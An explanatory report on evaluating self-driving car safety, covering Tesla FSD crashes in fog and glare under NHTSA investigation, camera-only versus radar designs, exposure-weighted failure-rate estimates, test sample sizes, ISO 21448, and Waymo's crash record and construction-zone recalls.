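Tesla's second argument is that its fleet gives it experience no other carmaker can match. In a post that NHTSA quotes, the company says its cars together cover half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. That is about 200 million miles a day, so a situation that happens once every 10 million miles would happen about 20 times a day. Tesla concludes that FSD can react safely to strange situations "no matter how rare".

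The volume of recordings is an advantage, but a person or a program has to find the useful ones. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling prevented it from identifying and analysing FSD crashes uniformly. NHTSA has asked how many examples of fog, glare and dust are in the detector's training and test data. That number is a better guide than total mileage to what the detector could have learned.

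More training also can't recover light that never reached the sensor. Tesla tries to handle glare with "direct photon counting", which appears to mean giving the network the sensor's raw readings before ordinary image processing discards detail. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary evaluation, reports Tesla's statement on an April 2025 earnings call that this eliminates degradation from glare. Raw readings could preserve faint differences in a bright image, but they can't restore a pixel that the sun has saturated. They are also less likely to help in thick fog or dust, which scatters light before it reaches the lens.

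A camera-only car can respond to poor visibility by slowing down. 试驾备忘录 reports that version 15 of FSD, released in November 2026, adjusts its speed control for bad weather. Slowing down would help even if the driver missed the warning, provided the software recognises the bad weather.

### Radar or lidar as a second source

The argument for radar is strongest in fog and dust. A car radar uses waves about 4 mm long, hundreds of times the width of a typical fog droplet, so they pass through with little loss. Lidar uses near-infrared light, whose wavelength is shorter than the droplets are wide, so fog scatters it much as it scatters visible light. But lidar supplies its own light, so it is useful in darkness and less vulnerable than a camera to a low sun.

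Radar also measures a moving vehicle's speed directly, so it is well suited to tracking the vehicles ahead that FSD lost or missed. It might not have saved the pedestrian, because people reflect radar weakly and the simple radars of 2021 were poor at picking out slow or stationary objects. Musk conceded to Electrek that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed. Electrek replies that such radar has been widely available for years.

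Whether a second sensor helps depends on how the software combines the two. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss a stopped car in 10% of foggy approaches, and their misses are independent. If either sensor can trigger braking, the car fails to detect the obstacle in only 1% of approaches, but it also brakes for both sensors' false alarms. If both have to agree, false alarms become rare, but the car misses the obstacle in 19% of approaches, nearly twice as often as with the camera alone. Musk's objection is a serious one to either fixed rule. Software that recognised when the camera was degraded could rely more on the radar only then, so a car with radar would still benefit from the kind of detector that NHTSA is investigating.

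Neither side of this dispute has much measured evidence from fog or glare. The closest comparison in the research described earlier is Xie and colleagues' test with darkened images. Adding lidar to the cameras helped a great deal, but lidar alone did slightly better than the combination, so a poor source, in this case the camera, can indeed do harm. Because the darkness was synthetic and the second sensor was lidar, these results don't settle whether adding radar would help in fog.

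NHTSA's request for detection distances could produce better evidence. The request covers the hardware in every version of FSD from 2020 onward, so it should include cars that still used radar. The document "Radar Saves Us" may contain some of the same evidence. Electrek thinks it almost certainly shows that radar catches situations cameras miss, but Electrek is guessing from the title. NHTSA has the document and says only that it appears relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

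### What the crash records can support

The nine crashes involved the whole system on public roads, with real drivers who may have been relying on it too much. The crash records cover fog and low sun, which the official track tests largely leave out. They also show that the warnings came late, which a test without a driver might not have measured.

Nobody can calculate a crash rate from the nine crashes, because there is no published figure for how far FSD drives in glare, fog or dust. Nine crashes in 10 million km of such driving would be 0.9 per million km, and nine in a billion km would be a hundredth of that. NHTSA has asked for mileage by driving mode and model but not by weather, so even a complete answer wouldn't provide the missing distance. The crash count also excludes near misses. If drivers step in successfully 99 times out of 100, nine crashes imply about 900 failures, most of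 which left no crash report.

The notices also lack a comparison group. Human drivers and cars with radar crash in fog and glare too, but the notices give no figures for either. A fair comparison would need similar roads, weather and drivers, because owners may switch FSD on mainly where driving is easy.

A crash with FSD engaged does not prove that FSD caused it. NHTSA counts a crash if the system was on at any time in the 15 s before it. A car at 25 m/s covers 375 m in that time. This rule sensibly includes crashes in which the software hands over control at the last moment, but it can also include crashes in which the driver had already taken over. A low sun may blind the driver as well as the camera, and an earlier alert might not have prevented the crash.

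The crash count may be too low. NHTSA believes Tesla's data problems could have led to under-reporting, and in October 2025 it was auditing reports that Tesla had filed several months or more after the crash, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025).

The public sees less of the crash evidence than NHTSA does. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes Teslas that stopped in live lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons they stopped from the public reports. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raises the same problem with later records. Tesla can also request confidential treatment for its answers in EA26002, so NHTSA may receive the evidence about radar without it becoming public.

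Engineers could run a more controlled test with the video and logs that NHTSA requested. They could replay each approach through several versions of FSD and record when each version detects the obstacle and when it issues an alert. This would show whether the updates alert the driver earlier, but not whether the driver would have used the extra seconds.

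## From sweep results to an estimate of real-world reliability

NHTSA has a count of Tesla crashes in poor visibility but no figure for how far the cars drove in it. A sweep has the opposite problem, because it produces a failure rate for each condition without showing how often cars meet that condition. An estimate of reliability on the road needs both:

P(failure) = Σ P(c) × P(failure | c)

P(c) is the share of driving in condition c, P(failure | c) is the failure rate in that condition, and the sum runs over all conditions. The conditions must cover all driving without overlapping, so a wet night must be counted under either "night" or "rain", or have its own category.

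Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a car fails to stop for a stationary vehicle. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Condition | Share of approaches | Failure rate | Failures per 100,000 approaches | Failures if low sun makes up 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary daylight | 70% | 0.01% | 7 | 6.8 |
| Dry night | 20% | 0.05% | 10 | 10 |
| Rain, day or night | 9% | 0.1% | 9 | 9 |
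| Low sun | 1% | 2% | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 100% | | 46 | 85.8 |

If the share of driving in low sun rises from 1% to 3% and the share in ordinary daylight falls to match, total failures increase by 87%. Moving the same two percentage points from daylight to dry night instead would increase them by less than 2%. The evaluator therefore needs accurate shares mainly for the conditions in which the car does badly, which are often the rarest and hardest to count.

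A plain average of the four failure rates would be 0.54%, or 540 failures per 100,000 approaches, nearly 12 times the weighted total. Summary scores in benchmarks such as RoboBEV weight every kind of damage equally. Equal weighting is reasonable for comparing detectors, but the resulting score is not a failure rate on the road.

### How often conditions occur and coincide

The right share for each condition depends on the unit used to measure driving. Low sun could account for 1% of the distance driven but 3% of approaches to stationary vehicles, because in winter the sun is low during the rush hours, when queues are longest. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), the automotive safety standard ISO 21448 requires evaluators to take into account this kind of dependence between a traffic situation and the condition that causes trouble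 in it.

Conditions also coincide more or less often than they would if they were independent. If 9% of driving is in rain and 20% is in darkness, 1.8% would be in both if the two were independent. Where most rain falls in winter, when nights are longer, the true share is higher, and a system that struggles only on rainy nights will fail more often than the calculation predicts.

Drivers and systems also change their own exposure. People put off journeys in thick fog, and a taxi operator can suspend its service. A car that keeps a long gap gets into fewer situations that call for hard braking. In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) object to an earlier method that estimated exposure from experienced human drivers on a set route, because an automated car on the same route would not meet the same situations equally often.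 The earlier method also simulated two troublesome conditions without considering how often either occurs.

Even a company with a strong reason to collect exposure data may not have it. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, compares its crash rate with that of human drivers. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for this because its figures for human mileage are annual averages.

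### What a few runs can establish

If a car's true failure rate is p, it gets through n independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that a clean set of runs leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large

Five runs without a failure are therefore consistent with a true failure rate of up to 45%. The approximation gives 60% for five runs, which is much too high, but for 30 runs it gives 10%, close to the exact 9.5%.

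In the invented example, the car fails in 2% of low-sun approaches. An evaluator who ran five low-sun tests would see no failures 90% of the time, and could then conclude only that the failure rate was below 45%. With 45% in the formula, the total could be as high as 476 failures per 100,000 approaches, compared with 46 at the 2% rate.

It takes about 150 runs without a failure to show that the failure rate in low sun is below 2%, but about 30,000 to show that the daylight rate is below 0.01%, far more than a test track can provide. Physical sweeps are therefore most useful for measuring failure rates in harsh conditions, where failures are frequent enough to observe. Estimates of reliability in ordinary daylight have to come mainly from simulation or road mileage.

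These figures assume independent runs. Repeating a stop with nearly the same images, as in the openpilot tests on rollers, gives less information than the same number of independent runs.

Even in simulation, measuring how often a rare failure occurs can take more runs than is practical. Innes and Ramamoorthy give the relative error of plain random sampling as about 1/√(Nμ), where N is the number of runs and μ is the failure probability. Estimating a one-in-a-million failure probability to within 1% would therefore take about 10 billion runs.

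### A hundred thousand combinations

Five factors at ten levels each make 100,000 combinations. Running each combination five times for one minute would take a real-time simulator almost a year. *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Tahir and Alexander, 2021) combines eight environmental factors at six levels each with 12 ways for two cars to meet at a T-junction, which makes about 20 million combinations.

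Changing one factor at a time requires few runs but would miss an interaction like the one suspected between camera height and pitch. Combinatorial sampling is a compromise in which the evaluator chooses runs so that every level of each factor appears at least once with every level of each other factor. Five factors with ten levels each have 1,000 such pairs of levels. Each run covers ten pairs, and about 120 well-chosen runs cover them all.

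The sweep can still miss a failure that needs three conditions together, such as low sun, a wet road and a black car. Any three of the factors have 1,000 combinations of levels, and 120 runs cover at most 12% of them. Most pairs also appear in only one or two runs, so a pair that causes a failure one time in ten will usually look safe.

Tahir and Alexander used a looser rule, which favours the levels that have appeared least often so far. They tested it by planting faults in the simulated car's software. The rule triggered about as many of the faults as random selection did, but they argue that it revealed more about the car's weaknesses.

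Adaptive search uses the results so far to choose the next runs. Innes and Ramamoorthy ran ten rounds of 100 simulated approaches. After each round they ranked the runs by danger, then adjusted the rate of missed detections so that the next round would resemble the most dangerous runs. This finds failures efficiently, but the share of runs that end in a crash depends on how well the search works, so that share is not a failure rate.

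The comparison with a cruder search shows how much the two numbers can differ. The cruder search made missed detections more common without learning from earlier rounds.

| Method | Runs ending in a crash | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain random sampling | 0 of 10,000 | 0 |
| Cruder search, 100 runs | 77 of 100 | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Cruder search, 1,000 runs | 748 of 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
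| Adaptive search | 52 of 100 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The cruder search produced more crashes, but nearly all of them involved sequences of misses that the modelled detector would almost never produce. Its standard error is also misleading. With 100 runs, the standard error was only 18% of the estimate, yet with 1,000 runs the estimate was 18,000 times larger. If a search hasn't found the most likely way to crash, its estimate of the crash probability can be far too low even when the relative standard error is small.

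To turn the results of a search into a failure rate, an evaluator has to weight each crash by how likely its conditions are on the road. A search over weather and light therefore needs the same exposure data as a sweep.

### Agreement between simulation and physical tests

A matched test repeats the same approach in a simulator and with a real car. Both can show the same conditions to be worst while giving very different failure rates. Suppose the simulator gives failure rates of 1%, 2% and 4% in three conditions, and the real rates are 10%, 20% and 40%. The correlation is perfect, but an estimate based on the simulated rates would be ten times too low.

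Of the driving studies described so far, the one by Beck and colleagues, which used a real car on rollers, came closest to a matched test. Its replays identified the worst conditions well.

Their fully simulated car made stopping look safer than it was and lane keeping look worse, so no single correction factor could fix both errors. It strayed farther from the lane centre than the real car because it reacted more sharply to steering commands. The simulated car's wheelbase was 20 cm longer than the real one's, which should have made it turn slightly less sharply. The mismatch therefore probably came from something else, such as delays in the real car's steering and brakes.

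Both cars received simulated images, so the comparison doesn't test whether the images affected the software as real weather would.

The estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ depends on how well the error model that Innes and Ramamoorthy used in place of images matches the real detector. The match is only moderate. Given one obstacle that the detector found and one that it missed, the model gives the found one the higher chance of detection about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model also can't produce false alarms, so it can't be used to estimate how often a car would brake needlessly.

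### Triggering conditions in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, published in June 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as specified but the specification or the technology is inadequate for the situation. ISO 26262 covers faults such as a failed sensor.

A triggering condition is the specific circumstance that sets off the hazardous behaviour. Putze and colleagues give the example of ice sheets on the roof of a truck ahead. The car's sensors can observe the ice only partly, so the car does not increase its distance. Another example would be low sun that hides a stopped vehicle from a camera.

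*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) summarises what the standard requires of a manufacturer. Engineers search systematically for weaknesses and the conditions that expose them. If the risk is too high, they change the system. They then test whether the remaining risk is within a preset limit, and monitor the system once it is in use. A sweep is most useful during the initial search, where it can show the rain intensity or camera angle at which failures begin.

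Like the weighted sum, the standard's account of risk includes the probability of encountering a triggering condition in use, called its "occurrence". But Putze and colleagues point out that the standard describes "occurrence" only in a note and never defines "hazardous behaviour", although several other definitions depend on that term. Two manufacturers could therefore calculate different risks from the same test results.

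The standard also distinguishes the acceptable level of risk (the acceptance criterion) from the evidence that a system has achieved it (the validation target). *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (2022) explains that engineers usually base the acceptance criterion on human crash or fatality rates. The validation target is an amount of testing in hours or representative miles. For instance, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 crashes with serious injury or death per million miles. By the 3/n rule, a system would have to cover about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it does better. Those miles would need the same mix of conditions as normal use, and a change to the software could make miles driven before it less relevant.

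ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* has separate clauses for evaluating known and unknown scenarios. A sweep covers only conditions that someone thought to vary, so it mainly helps evaluate known scenarios.

### What regulators ask of a simulator

According to Putze and colleagues, the UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires assessors to be competent in ISO 21448, and under German rules, complying with the standard counts as meeting the state of the art.

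The UN rules for driverless vehicles, adopted on 24 June 2026, accept validated simulation as part of the evidence that a system poses no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The manufacturer presents its evidence in a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists an amendment that requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations, and records that the text submitted for the vote included it. A manufacturer that relied on CARLA's rain setting would presumably have to disclose that the setting doesn't change the tyres' grip.

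The draft rules do not set a pass mark for a simulated sweep. A session report on GlobalAutoRegs describes them as relying more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria. How much a simulation result counts therefore depends largely on how well the manufacturer can show that it matches physical tests, and on whether the assessors are convinced.

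### Waymo's record on the road

A fleet's crash record already reflects how often the cars meet each condition, so you can calculate an overall crash rate without separate data on this. Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

Waymo had about three crashes with serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance, a reduction of 95%. Because there were so few crashes, the estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 85% to 99%.

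A separate IIHS study also found a large difference between Waymo's cars and human drivers. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The table compares Waymo's results by city with the IIHS figures in ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

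| City | Reduction in injury crashes (Waymo) | Reduction in crashes (IIHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% | 76% |
| Los Angeles | 65% | 71% |
| San Francisco | 90% | 35% |

The two studies agree closely except in San Francisco. They cover different mileage and may count different crashes, so both figures could be right. The choice of human benchmark probably matters too. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and the resulting injury crash rate for human drivers is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

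The overall rate also doesn't show how results differ by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes. The front-to-rear figure includes crashes in which another driver ran into the back of a Waymo, so it does not measure how well the cars brake.

Even 271 million miles of driving may provide little evidence about rare conditions. Suppose 0.1% of those miles, about 271,000, were in thick fog. Human drivers, at their average rate, would have about one injury crash in 271,000 miles. If Waymo had none, its true rate in fog could still be nearly three times the human average.

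The record also provides little evidence about places Waymo has not served. The cities it covers have no appreciable snow, and its human benchmark excludes freeways. According to analysts cited in Quartz (2026), the cars are restricted to pre-mapped urban roads. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that the vehicles and software keep changing, so some of the miles were driven by a system that no longer exists. Waymo's cars also carry lidar and radar, so their record is not evidence about driving with cameras alone.

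### Freeway construction zones

In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the problem to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems and had updated the software on all its driverless vehicles by 29 June.

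On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Sataua reports that California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways six days later, citing these entries and a separate incident in which a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

A sweep of rain, sun angle or camera height would not have revealed this problem, because it doesn't change the layout of the road. In the weighted sum, a condition that nobody has listed adds nothing to the estimated failure rate, however often cars fail in it. Waymo's crash statistics would not have revealed the problem either, since the company says the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Regulators learned of the danger from how the cars behaved.

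Even a test in the right weather can miss a failure if it scores only detection. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* describes another recall, which followed an incident on 20 April. An empty Waymo detected a flooded stretch of road that it might not have been able to cross, slowed down and drove on.
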